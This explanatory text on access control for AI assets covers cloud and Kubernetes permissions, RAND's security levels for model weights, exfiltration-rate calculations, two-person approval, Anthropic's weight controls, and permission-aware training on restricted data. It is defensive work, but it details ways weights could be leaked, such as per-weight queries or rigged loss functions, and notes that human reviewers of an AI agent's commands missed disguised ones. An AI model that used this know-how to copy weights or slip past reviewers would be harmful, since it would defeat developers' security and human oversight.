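Suppose the server's identity policy allows reading and writing, the resource policy allows reading, the boundary allows only reading, and the organisation's limits allow everything. The union is {read, write}, and the boundary cuts it to {read}, the same result as on Linux. AWS (2025) gives the order of the checks in draft documentation for its European Sovereign Cloud. When the server asks to write:

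1. AWS searches every applicable policy for a deny that matches the request. One is enough to refuse it, but here there is none.
2. The organisation's limits must allow the request, and they do.
3. AWS looks for an allow in the resource policy and the identity policy, and finds one in the identity policy.
4. The boundary must also allow the request. It does not, so AWS refuses.

The formula has an exception. Programs in AWS often work by taking on a temporary identity, called a role, and each use of a role is a session. If the resource policy gives the role permission to write, the boundary still blocks writing. But if the policy gives that permission to the server's current session or to an individual user, it takes effect even though the boundary does not include it. An explicit deny would still block it, so a company that wants to rule out writing under all circumstances should explicitly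 deny it rather than just leave it out of the boundary.

AWS's key management service applies a stricter rule to encryption keys. The key's own policy must allow access, so an identity policy alone cannot grant permission to decrypt the weights.

### The same request in Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs programs across a cluster of machines, and AI companies use it for training and inference jobs. It controls access to its own objects, such as a stored secret that holds the key to the weights. In this example, the inference server needs to read that secret. Its service account, the identity the program uses, has a role that allows only this. But an old rule also gives every service account in the same namespace (a named division of the cluster) the built-in "edit" role, which can read and write most objects there.

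Kubernetes usually controls access through role-based access control (RBAC). Its *Using RBAC Authorization* page describes permissions as "purely additive", meaning that there are no deny rules. The server's request to overwrite the secret therefore succeeds because the old role allows it, even though the new one does not. To block the request, someone has to find and remove the old rule. Adding a stricter role would not help, because Kubernetes RBAC has no equivalent of the Linux mask or the AWS boundary.

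A cluster can run other authorization modules alongside RBAC. Kubernetes' *Authorization* page for version 1.36 explains that the system checks the modules in order and stops at the first one that allows or denies the request. If none does either, the system denies the request. RBAC can allow a request but cannot deny one, so it leaves any request it doesn't allow to the modules after it. A company that keeps its old permissive module running behind RBAC during a migration therefore allows anything that either module allows.

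Some restrictions depend on the contents of a request, which RBAC does not examine. For example, a company might want Alice to create storage volumes, but only of the "dev" type. *KEP-5681* (Käldström, 2025), a proposal to change Kubernetes, describes the current workaround. An administrator grants Alice permission to create any volume and writes a separate rule that rejects the wrong types at admission, a later stage of request processing. Alice temporarily has too much access if the administrator activates the grant before the rule, or deletes the rule before the grant. Käldström proposes letting an authorization module approve a request conditionally and having Kubernetes enforce the condition at admission.

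### A small policy and six tests

The following policy covers a training job, an evaluation job and the process that releases finished weights:

```
refuse everything that no rule allows

1  allow training-job     to read         dataset
2  allow training-job     to read, write  checkpoint
                             if checkpoint.run = training-job.run
3  allow evaluation-job   to call         inference-interface
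4  allow evaluation-job   to write        scores
5  allow release-process  to read         checkpoint
                             if checkpoint.approved = yes
6  allow release-process  to write        final-weights
7  deny  everyone         to write        checkpoint
                             if checkpoint.approved = yes

a deny overrides any allow
```

Six requests show whether it does what its author intended:

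| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Run 12's training job saves a new checkpoint for run 12 | Allowed | Rule 2 |
| Run 12's training job reads a checkpoint from run 11 | Refused | The runs differ, and no other rule applies |
| The evaluation job reads a checkpoint | Refused | No rule allows it; the job can call the interface |
| The release process reads an unapproved checkpoint | Refused | Rule 5's condition fails |
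| Run 12's training job overwrites its own approved checkpoint | Refused | Rule 2 allows it, but rule 7 denies it |
| Run 12's training job changes its checkpoint's label to "approved" | Allowed | Rule 2, if "write" covers labels |

The last result comes from a mistake in the policy. A person should approve checkpoints, but a training job that can write its checkpoint's labels can approve its own work, and the release process will then accept it. The policy's author can fix this by making "approve" a separate operation, changing "write" so that it no longer covers labels, and adding a rule that lets a release manager approve checkpoints. Without that rule, nobody could approve a checkpoint, so none could be released.

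The policy would also need changes to run on a real system. A Linux access control list has no conditions, so rule 2 would need a separate account for each training run. Kubernetes roles cannot express rule 7, because they can only grant permissions, not deny them.

Kubernetes has a command for tests like these, `kubectl auth can-i`, which returns "yes" or "no" for a given request, such as Dave listing the secrets in a namespace. Käldström points out that the result leaves out restrictions that apply only at admission, so a request can get a "yes" and still fail. Tests also cover only the requests somebody thought of, and automated policy analysis is intended to cover the others.

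### Rules that allow more than they seem to

A wildcard, usually written `*`, matches every object or operation of some kind, including those that do not exist yet. A rule that lets all staff read `models/*` may be harmless while the folder holds only published models, but it also lets them read any unreleased weights saved there later. An empty field can have the same effect. In a Kubernetes role, an empty list of object names means every name.

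The names of operations can also mislead. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that permission to "list" secrets lets a user read their contents as well as their names. Permission to "get" `nodes/proxy`, which sounds like read access, lets a user run commands in every program on a machine and bypass the audit log.

Systems handle inherited permissions differently. In a relationship system, a file can take its permissions from its folder at every check, so moving a checkpoint into a widely shared folder may share the checkpoint. A Linux directory can have a default list, but the system copies it to a file only when the file is created. If an administrator later tightens the default list, existing checkpoints keep their old permissions.

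An owner who checks only the entries stored in an access control list can badly underestimate how many people have access, especially when groups contain other groups. The list may show only "evaluators", while that group contains "contractors", which contains an outside firm's whole staff. In Zanzibar, the "Read" command returns the stored entries, which leave out access that comes from general rules. The "Expand" command follows those rules to work out the full set of users and groups with access.

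A public link opens a file for anyone who has the address. It works like a capability, so the file's list of named users does not show who has the link. Kubernetes has a similar risk because it includes a built-in group for users who have not logged in. If an administrator gives this group a permission, everyone who can reach the cluster's control interface over the network gets it.

If an administrator deletes a user's account but not the Kubernetes permissions attached to the username, an attacker who manages to create an account with the same name gets all those permissions.

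### Permissions that amount to someone else's access

Some permissions matter because of the identities they open up. If a subject s can act as another subject t, s effectively has all of t's access in addition to its own:

reach(s) = own(s) ∪ reach(t), for every t that s can act as

For example, the Kubernetes "edit" role cannot view or change any roles, so it looks safe to give to an engineer who needs to start programs. But the engineer can start a program under any service account in the namespace, including the inference server's. That program can then read the key to the weights, even if nobody gave the engineer permission to read it. Every check passes, and the system attributes the read to the inference server. Kubernetes advises treating boundaries inside a namespace as weak and putting work that needs different levels of trust in different namespaces.

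The same thing can happen without Kubernetes. In the sample register, 30 engineers can write to the training code, which a build system turns into the training job. If nobody reviews their changes, any of them can add a line that copies the dataset or alters a checkpoint, and the line will run with the training job's permissions. The dataset's list shows one training job, but 30 more people can use that job's access.

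Someone who can edit permissions may be able to grant themselves any they lack. To prevent this, Kubernetes stops users from creating or assigning roles that contain permissions they don't have. Administrators can exempt a user from these restrictions by granting the "escalate" and "bind" operations, which therefore deserve as much caution as the permissions they unlock. The right to issue login tokens for service accounts deserves the same caution. In AWS, someone who can edit a resource policy may be able to escape their own permissions boundary by naming their user account in the policy.

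Sandhu and colleagues suggest separating administrative roles from ordinary ones and making them mutually exclusive, so that the people who manage permissions cannot use them. This stops an administrator from opening the weights directly, but the administrator can still grant access to a colleague or to a second account of their own that the system treats as a different person's.

Impersonation, in which one account openly acts as another, has legitimate uses, such as letting a support program perform a task for a user. Kubernetes' *User Impersonation* explains that the impersonator can normally do anything the other user could. Kubernetes 1.36 also includes a narrower form, on by default. *KEP-5284*, the proposal for this form, requires an account to have one permission to impersonate a particular user and another for each kind of action it takes as that user. A monitoring program could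 then list a user's running jobs without gaining the user's access to the weights.

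## Restricting access to model weights

In the sample register, only a release job can write the final weights and only the inference server can read them. At a large AI company, many more people have reasons to use the weights. Researchers fine-tune the model or study how it works internally, and engineers copy it to new data centres. If the company gives all of them read access, any of them can take a copy, and so can anyone who steals one of their accounts.

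A stolen copy of a model's weights is worth a great deal because it spares the thief the cost of training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. Running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but may be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

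Most work with model weights does not require anyone to see the numbers themselves, and the files are so large that copying them takes time and shows up in network traffic. Both facts help the owner protect the weights, and RAND's advice on access makes use of them.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They collected 38 methods of stealing weights, from simple deception of employees to a military takeover, and estimated how likely five classes of attacker would be to succeed with each. In an example from the press release, RAND (2024) estimated that an amateur would have a less than 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a model's machine learning software, while the most capable states would have a more than 80 percent chance. These figures are rounded averages of expert opinion,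 since nobody has statistics on attempts to steal weights.

RAND then defined a security level for each class of attacker and listed the measures that would probably stop that class:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main rule on access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Only relevant groups of employees have access, and a log records it |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights stay on servers, and employees log in with hardware keys |
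| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Employees use the weights through interfaces that make copying hard |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits all the data that leaves the weights' environment |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Outside production use, weights stay on a network with no outside connection |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND describes the levels as a rough guide for security teams, not a set of requirements, but other groups have built on them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a standard for AI data centres based on the top level.

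### Access rules from SL1 to SL3

Suppose a researcher wants to know why a model makes mistakes in arithmetic, and expects to find the answer in the weights.

At SL1, a company gives access to the groups of employees who need it, using a few broad roles such as engineering or IT. A log records which account opened the weights and when. A researcher in the right group may be able to download the weights to a laptop. RAND expects an SL1 company to keep most, but not necessarily all, copies of the weights in a cloud provider's data centres, and to trust employees to keep sensitive files on company devices.

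SL2 confines the weights to servers. The researcher can connect only from the company's internal network or through an encrypted link to it, and must use a hardware security key at every interaction, or again after a short period such as 60 seconds. The system records each interaction in a log that nobody can edit. The same rules cover any code that can reach the weights and any settings that affect their security. The researcher may copy the weights to another server, but the copy needs the same protection, and the company must block unprotected copies or search for them regularly.

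In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She added that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights.

SL2 also leaves a large gap because the whole development team can have access to the weights. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at SL2 but does not expect this level to stop them. A hardware key is good evidence that the person logging in is the researcher, but it doesn't show what the researcher intends to do with the weights.

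SL3 should stop insiders as well as criminal groups. The company keeps the weights in a small number of centrally managed places, and researchers can no longer make their own copies. RAND also caps the number of people with each kind of flexible access:

- 100 people may run their own code on the weights, with a limit on how much output they can take away.
- 50 people may work with the weights directly on an isolated network.
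- 20 people may make copies.

Nobody has persistent access to the model weights, so anyone with access must renew their permissions periodically. The company also screens employees with access every six months. No outside service has access to the weights.

The caps get lower as the possible damage grows. Someone with a limited output channel might need years to extract a model, while someone who can copy it needs to misuse that permission only once.

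### Using the weights without reading them

Under SL3, the arithmetic researcher can be fully authorized to work with the weights but still have no permission to read them outside an isolated room, because, according to RAND, direct read access makes copying trivial. An access control list that lets a researcher read the weights to study them also lets that researcher read them to steal them. SL3 therefore replaces "read" with narrower operations, much as Lampson's compiler owner let customers call a program they could not read. RAND describes three kinds of interface that a company could use, though the company's security team may reject or add to them.

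**Reviewed functions.** The weights stay on the server, and the company lets people use them only through functions that its security team has examined and found hard to abuse. For ordinary use, one function accepts text and returns the model's output. For fine-tuning, RAND suggests two more, which only trusted researchers may call. The first runs the model forwards, taking embedding vectors (lists of numbers that represent the input) and returning the last layer's output. The second runs it backwards, taking gradients for the last layer, which indicate how that output should change, and returning the corresponding gradients for the inputs.

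The review has to look for code that leaks the weights indirectly, as well as code that copies them outright. A program can copy a whole model by repeatedly calling a function that returns a single weight by its position. If the model has 500 billion weights and the function answers a million calls a second, this takes less than six days. RAND also warns against letting engineers supply their own loss function, the formula that scores a model's errors during training. An engineer could write one that returns the value of a weight instead of a score. The inference server that opened any file a caller named would also fail such a review.

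RAND wants the code that touches the weights to be simple and use as little outside software as possible. This resembles Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to test completely.

**Any code, with limited output.** Research is often too unpredictable for a fixed set of functions, so this interface lets the researcher run any program on the server that holds the weights. The program can read all of the weights. A one-way connection carries code and data in, and another carries results out at a strictly limited rate. For example, the researcher could search the weights for the parts of the model that handle addition and take out a page of findings.

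**An isolated network** lets the researcher run any code and see unlimited output, but only on computers with no outside network connection and with USB ports, Bluetooth and other links disabled. Guards or other checks keep storage devices from entering or leaving the room. The protection relies on people being able to carry out only a little information in their memory or on paper. RAND considers this promising for the most flexible work, but it costs more than the alternatives and is hard to extend to many people. It may also become less reliable as digital devices get easier to hide.

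These rules would disrupt existing work. RAND points out that popular software for debugging models and studying their internals gives its users full access to the weights, so it would need changes to work with the first two interfaces. A company also needs a separate procedure for legitimate copies, such as those for a new data centre. Each time a company makes such copies, several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, have to approve them and fix their number in advance.

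### How long a theft would take

RAND gives 400 KB an hour as an example of an output limit. Over a year, that comes to

400 KB × 24 × 365 ≈ 3.5 GB

A thief who used the channel's full capacity without interruption could copy 0.35 percent of a model with 1 TB of weights each year, and would need 285 years to copy all of it.

RAND also suggests a far more generous quota of 1 GB a month for each approved researcher, with a hard limit on the number of accounts, for example 50. At 12 GB a year each, 50 accounts could together take out 600 GB a year, or 60 percent of the file. RAND's example of a safe total is less than 1 percent a year, which for this model would be 10 GB. Even one account could exceed that. The 50 quotas together would stay below 1 percent only if the weights took up more than 60 TB.

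A thief may not need the whole file. Companies often store each weight as a 16-bit number, but versions that keep only 4 bits per weight still perform decently, so RAND advises companies to assume that a thief would take one of those. Many large models also consist of "experts", parts that handle different inputs, and RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. The time needed is

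t = (S × b/16 × f) / (n × q)

where S is the size of the 16-bit file, b the number of bits the thief keeps per weight, f the fraction of the weights copied, n the number of accounts and q the quota of each. For the 1 TB model:

| What the thief takes | Size | Through one 400 KB-an-hour channel | One account with 1 GB a month | 50 such accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights at 16 bits | 1 TB | 285 years | 83 years | 20 months |
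| All the weights at 4 bits | 250 GB | 71 years | 21 years | 5 months |
| A quarter of the weights at 4 bits | 62.5 GB | 18 years | 5 years | 38 days |

RAND argues that even several researchers using their full quotas nonstop would take so long to steal a model that the theft would be less feasible or less useful. This is convincing for one account, because a model stolen over 21 years would be worthless by the end, but much less so for all 50 accounts together, which could take a model in five months, when it may still be among the best available. All 50 researchers are unlikely to be dishonest, but an intruder could get the same result by taking over the system that enforces the quotas. A company can guard against this by putting a second limit on the shared connection, enforced by a device that does not depend on the quota system.

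The second limit has to be low. RAND advises assuming that the effective size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file, because thieves may find further ways to shrink what they need. For the 1 TB model that means 100 GB, so a limit of 1 percent a year is 1 GB for all users combined, or about 1.7 MB a month for each of 50 researchers.

Whether a researcher could work within a limit of 1.7 MB a month depends on the kind of results they need. RAND estimates that a person can read at most about 100 bits a second, or 45 KB an hour, so 1.7 MB is about 37 hours of reading. A researcher who exports short written findings might never reach the limit. One who exports charts or detailed records of the model's internal activity could reach it in minutes, and would have to do that work on the isolated network.

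All these figures rest on uncertain assumptions. RAND notes that nobody yet knows whether a thief could use 1 percent of a model's weights. If 1 percent is useless, the limit is stricter than necessary. But the approach also depends on dangerous models being large. If much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities, a limit that still allows useful work may no longer prevent their theft.

### Requiring a second person

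Multiparty authorization, a form of Saltzer and Schroeder's separation of privilege, requires two or more people to approve an action before it can happen. At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, including the code for interfaces to the weights. Without this rule, one engineer could remove the output limit and then use the interface as intended.

Suppose an attacker has a 1 percent chance each year of gaining control of any particular employee's account. If copying the weights requires two particular accounts, and the attacker's chances with each are independent, the chance of getting both is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 percent. But if a storage administrator can open the files directly, the attacker can bypass the approval system by taking over the administrator's account. The total chance then rises to about 1.01 percent, so the second approver adds inconvenience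 while providing almost no protection.

RAND names three ways in which such a route can exist:

- The approval system has an override, such as a "force submit" command for emergencies.
- Someone can reach the files without going through the approval system, as the storage administrator can.
- The approval software has a flaw that lets an attacker skip the check.

In the earlier examples, the nightly backup held the checkpoint under a weaker access control list, and 30 engineers could change the code that ran with the training job's permissions. To find routes like these, a security team has to start from the weights and list every account, program and physical path that leads to them, including those meant for repairs and emergencies. RAND's SL5 even forbids any way to recover a lost encryption key, because an attacker could also use the recovery procedure.

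The second person can also fail, because an approver who has seen hundreds of legitimate requests may stop reading them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes this problem among employees who review commands that an AI coding agent wants to run. Their review appeared weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because almost none of the commands were malicious. Approvals for access to weights should be rarer, which may keep approvers more alert. A company can test their alertness by occasionally sending them a request they should refuse.

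### Anthropic's measures

Anthropic has published more detail than most companies about how it restricts access to its weights. In May 2025 it introduced a stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), with its model Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 is the company's own standard and differs from RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access to the weights has to do three things:

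1. Log in with a physical security key.
2. Give a reason for the request.
3. Get approval from a second person at the time of the request.

The permission then expires automatically after a limited period. Because few people have access at any one time, the security team also has less activity to watch.

Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the environments that hold weights, and to block suspicious traffic when unusual amounts are leaving. It called these controls preliminary and did not publish the limits, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation above for Claude. The company expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would have great difficulty copying the weights unnoticed. It reported that setting limits had already improved its ability to detect attacks, because its engineers had to find out what data was leaving and why.

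These were two of Anthropic's more than 100 security controls, many of which followed established practice elsewhere. The company still had exceptions to its controls and ways around them, and listed reducing both as future work. As the administrator example shows, a single exception can remove most of the protection that a second approver adds.

Under ASL-3, Anthropic aimed to protect model weights from "basic" insiders, meaning employees who have no access to the systems that process weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, who have persistent access to those systems or can request temporary access. Two-party approval restrains these employees most directly and may well stop some of them, but Anthropic did not claim that its protections as a whole would. RAND's SL3, by contrast, includes disgruntled employees among the attackers that a company should be able to stop.

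Anthropic's February 2026 report listed ten notable controls on weights. Besides second-person approval and bandwidth limits, several of them restrict where a request can come from or where data can go:

- Only approved company devices can log in to systems that contain weights.
- Systems reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, even if the request carries valid credentials.
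- Storage rules prevent anyone from writing weights to a location outside the company's protected area.
- Privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour.

The second of these helps against stolen credentials, because a thief cannot use them from their own computer. It does little against an employee at a company desk or an intruder who has taken over an approved laptop.

Anthropic published another risk report in August. It again listed ten controls and blacked out caveats on six of them without identifying which six, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary. Anthropic said that neither it nor any other developer of the most advanced models could yet stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers who use previously unknown flaws. It expected protection to get harder because it was adding computing capacity from several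 providers whose security varied, and because every improvement in the controls on its public interface made stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

Outside judgments are similar. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) summarised a Financial Times report that security assessments had placed both companies at or below RAND's SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the two companies' security, said neither had fully reached SL3.

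### RAND's 2026 framework for SL3

The 2024 report gave about 40 measures for SL3 beyond those for the two lower levels, and described many of them in only a sentence or two. RAND's more detailed framework, *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, sets out 262 controls against organized criminals and insiders. RAND adapted them from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, to counter 31 methods of attack that it considers highly feasible.

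The new framework draws on the NIST catalogue, which many security teams and auditors already know, so a company can compare the framework with its existing controls and identify what it needs to add or adapt for weights. Anthropic said in 2025 that its own programme drew on the catalogue.

RAND designed the framework so that a company could introduce it in steps over six to 12 months. A company starting with nothing would have to add five to ten controls a week. Experience suggests this timeline may be optimistic. In May 2024, RAND named seven urgent measures, including keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access and making the interfaces harder to abuse. It found that none was widely used, but that companies could achieve all of them within a year. More than two years later, the assessments reported by the Financial Times still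 put two of the leading companies at or below SL3.

### How many people should have access

The experts RAND consulted for its 2024 report mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, but disagreed more at each higher level. They particularly disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a company could not secure its weights without cutting that number drastically, for example to the low tens. Others said such a cut was unnecessary, impractical or not worth the cost.

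Simple arithmetic supports the first group. If each person has an independent chance p each year of turning dishonest or losing control of their account, the chance that this happens to at least one of n people is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person with access independently has a 1 percent chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 63 percent with 100 people, 39 percent with 50, 18 percent with 20 and 10 percent with 10. A smaller group is also easier to watch. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40 percent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

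The other side can answer that the formula counts compromised people but leaves out how much harm each could do. One of 100 researchers behind a strict output limit could steal very little in a year. For the 20 people who can make copies, requiring a second approval reduces the risk more than halving the group. Cutting the 20 to 10 reduces the yearly chance of a compromise from 18 percent to 10. If all 20 keep their access but two must approve each copy, an attacker has to compromise at least two of them, and the yearly chance of that is 1.7 percent. This comparison overstates the benefit of a second approval, because one phishing campaign or one flaw in company laptops can compromise several people at once. It also assumes that nobody has another route to the files.

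Restricting access has drawbacks that the formula leaves out. If only ten people may experiment on a model's internals, the company loses the ideas that everyone else would have tried, including ideas for making the model safer. Thiergart supports much stronger security, but argues that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret government programmes would reduce productivity too much for AI companies to accept. Rosen wants companies to restrict employees' access further, although this could slow the development of their models.

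RAND concludes that better interfaces can ease much of the conflict, since a company that gives people safer ways to use the weights has less reason to exclude them. That seems right for most researchers, but it does not help the few whose work requires direct access or full copies. The argument for limiting access to very few people is therefore strongest for those two kinds of access.

### Whether output limits work

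RAND's experts argued even more heatedly about limiting output. Some thought it would be extremely useful for preventing theft and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought it would fail and severely harm legitimate use.

The two sides may partly have had different limits in mind. At SL3, RAND applies the limit only to researchers who run their own code. The company can still send answers to customers through reviewed functions, with monitoring for signs of theft, such as a jump in traffic or large amounts of output that no human could read. At SL4, the limit covers every connection between the weights' environment and the outside world, and hardware enforces it, for example through cables that can carry only a little data. RAND suggests a yearly total of perhaps 5 percent of the weights' size, but says more research is needed to set the figure properly.

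For the 1 TB model, 5 percent is 50 GB a year, or about 1.6 KB a second. A token of English text is roughly four bytes, so the environment could send about 400 tokens a second. That might be enough for a small research group, but a data centre with millions of customers produces far more. A company could divide its servers into many small environments, each with its own copy of the weights and its own allowance, but an attacker who controlled several environments could combine their allowances, and the company would have more copies to protect.

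A much looser limit can still help to detect a theft. To copy 1 TB in a day, a thief has to send an average of 11.6 MB per second. If an environment normally sends much less than that, an automatic system can detect the difference and cut the connection, as Anthropic's is supposed to do. A thief can avoid detection by sending the weights slowly enough to blend in with ordinary traffic, so this kind of limit mainly works against fast copying. Neither kind of limit prevents someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

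In 2024, RAND judged SL5, the level of protection needed against the most capable states, impossible to achieve at the time. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes separate facilities for running finished models at that level, and says that companies could build them today with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Staff would have restricted physical access, the software would stay fixed, and the centre would have few outside connections. Because these constraints make such centres unsuitable for general use, RAND recommends them for pilot projects, national security and emergency response.

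## Restricting access to training data and retrieved documents

Restricting access to the weights protects only part of the information a model was trained on. The training documents have separate read and edit permissions, and the trained model may repeat passages from them to anyone allowed to query it.

### Reading, changing and training on a dataset

A company should grant permission to read a dataset, write to it and train on it separately. Limits on reading prevent disclosure, and limits on writing prevent poisoning, in which somebody plants false or malicious examples to change what a model learns. Limits on training prevent unauthorized use. For example, a hospital might let a company read patient records to investigate a fault but not train on them, and some data licences forbid commercial use.

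An ordinary access control list cannot distinguish training on a file from reading it, because a training job opens files like any other program. To enforce this distinction, the company can give training jobs their own service accounts and configure the training cluster to reject any dataset not approved for training. This works only on machines the company controls, because someone who can download the data can train on it elsewhere.

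The rules for one dataset might be:

```
allow contractor    to read, write  dataset/draft
allow data-lead     to approve      dataset/draft
allow training-job  to read, train  dataset/v7
allow training-job  to write        runs/12
deny  everyone      to write        dataset/v7
```

When the data lead approves the draft, the system copies it to a new fixed version and records its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the data changes. The job checks the hash before training starts. If the job read the draft instead, a contractor could add examples after the review, and nobody could later tell exactly what data the model was trained on. The job writes its checkpoints to a separate folder because a faulty or hijacked job that could write to the dataset might damage later models as well as its own.

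A fixed version of a dataset preserves everything the reviewer approved, including any poisoned examples the reviewer missed. But it lets investigators find those examples and identify every model trained on them.

### Microsoft's 38-terabyte exposure

In July 2020, Microsoft's AI researchers published a link that let strangers read and change their files. The link was in a public code repository, where visitors could use it to download image recognition models from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. It contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, a signed code that gives access to anyone who has the link.

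Wiz, the security company that discovered the problem, reports in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* that the token covered the whole storage account. Besides the models, the account held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers. The backups contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees.

The token also granted full control, so a visitor could delete or overwrite any file. The models were in a format that can run code when loaded, so an attacker could have replaced them with malicious versions and attacked everyone who trusted Microsoft's repository. Wiz did not report that anyone had done this.

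The token was originally set to expire on 5 October 2021. On 6 October 2021, somebody extended it to 6 October 2051. Wiz reported the link on 22 June 2023 and Microsoft disabled it two days later, after it had been public for almost three years. During that time, the storage account looked private to anyone who inspected its settings. Users create this kind of token on their own computers, and Azure keeps no record of it. To cancel one, the owner has to replace the account's key, which also cancels every other token signed with that key.

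Microsoft (2023) said the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. Its scanner had found the link, but the finding was wrongly marked as a false positive. Microsoft fixed that fault and extended its scanning of public code to any SAS token with excessive permissions or an expiry date too far in the future. It advised users to limit each token to the files and operations needed and to have it expire within an hour.

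A link in a public repository needs to last longer than an hour. Wiz's advice to keep public files in a separate storage account works better for such links, because a mistake in the link then exposes only files the owner meant to publish. The link still has to be read-only, or strangers could replace the models.

### Why training discards the access control list

Every document in a company can have a list of readers, but a training job turns all the documents into adjustments to the same weights, and those lists do not carry over. Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, drew the strict conclusion. Since models can memorise and reproduce training data, only people who may read the whole training set can safely query the model. For training documents d₁ to dₙ:

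safe users = readers(d₁) ∩ readers(d₂) ∩ … ∩ readers(dₙ)

Suppose a company wants to fine-tune a model on its engineering notes, customer tickets and security reports. The groups of people who may read them overlap:

| Model trained on | People who can safely query it |
|---|---|
| Engineering notes | 60 |
| Customer tickets | 40 |
| Security reports | 15 |
| Notes and tickets | 20 |
| Notes and reports | 10 |
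| Tickets and reports | 6 |
| All three | 4 |

In total, 60 + 40 + 15 − 20 − 10 − 6 + 4 = 83 people can read at least one collection, but only four can safely use a model trained on all three. If the company lets all 83 use it, a support agent who may read only the tickets could ask it about an unrepaired security flaw. A single document can shrink the group further. If the notes include a memo that only two people may read, at most two can safely use a model trained on the notes.

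The rule pessimistically assumes that the model might repeat anything, but fine-tuned models do memorise a great deal. Segal, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *DOMBA*, planted a phrase of seven random words 30 times in each restricted part of two datasets, one of recipes and one of film reviews. After ordinary fine-tuning on the film reviews, the model was typically more likely to produce the planted phrase than all but about one in 270 million phrases of the same length. For the recipes, the figure was one in 23,000.

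Differential privacy, a common defence, adds noise during training to limit how much any one person's data can affect the model. In its usual form, changing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance. The factor is 2.7 for ε = 1 and about 22,000 for ε = 10. Wutschitz and colleagues note that values of ε up to 10 have stopped known attacks in practice, even though the formal guarantee at ε = 10 is very weak.

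Differential privacy is poorly suited to protecting workplace secrets because a secret project usually appears in many people's messages. If 20 people write about it, the exponent in the privacy bound can grow from ε to 20ε. Segal and colleagues make the same objection and add that enough noise to hide a whole topic would make the model impractical to use.

### Leaving data out, or training one model per group

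The simplest remedy is to leave data out. If the company excludes the security reports, the model in the example can safely serve 20 people instead of four. If it also excludes the tickets, the model can serve 60. The company loses whatever the model would have learned from the excluded collections, but that loss may be small if the collections are small or rarely relevant.

Alternatively, the company can train a separate model for each combination of collections that somebody is allowed to read. There are 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations of n collections, so ten collections could require 1,023 models. Most companies would use far fewer models, but they would have to retrain models whenever documents moved between collections.

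Separate models also have less data to learn from. Segal and colleagues measured the effect using perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. On recipes, one model trained on everything scored 15.6, while models trained on a single category averaged 27.9. On film reviews, the scores were 41.6 and 54.2.

Their own method, DOMBA, recovers most of the difference. It divides the restricted groups into two halves and trains a model on each. When the system writes an answer, it scores each possible next word by the lower of the two models' relative probabilities. Common words keep high scores because both models learned ordinary English, but a code name that appears in only one model's training data gets a low score. To serve a particular group, the system also takes the model that wasn't trained on that group's documents and fine-tunes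 it on them.

DOMBA scored 16.9 on recipes and 42.5 on film reviews, close to the unrestricted model. It greatly reduced leakage but did not eliminate it. The planted phrases became much harder to extract, as DOMBA assigned a higher probability to about one in seven other phrases than to the planted one for recipes, and to about one in five for films. Another test measured how well attackers could tell real secrets from decoys, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Attackers scored 0.54 on recipes and 0.62 on films, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 against the unrestricted model.

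The method must run two models for every answer, and it does not protect secrets that appear in both halves. Segal and colleagues tested it on a model with only 117 million weights, so its performance on a large modern model is uncertain.

### Adapters with their own permissions

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves. A company can keep the main model fixed, train one adapter on each collection, and switch on only the adapters that a user's permissions allow. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early version, which also let a company remove data later. The main model must not be trained on restricted data, or the intersection rule applies to it again.

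Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, compared three ways to serve someone with access to several collections:

- Switch on all the permitted adapters and average their effects. This needs no further training, but the adapters interfere with each other, and performance collapsed beyond two collections.
- Merge the adapters in advance for each combination of permissions. This coped better with larger combinations, but still got worse as the number of adapters grew.
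- Train a new adapter on each permitted combination. This worked best, but again may require a separate adapter for each of up to 2ⁿ − 1 combinations.

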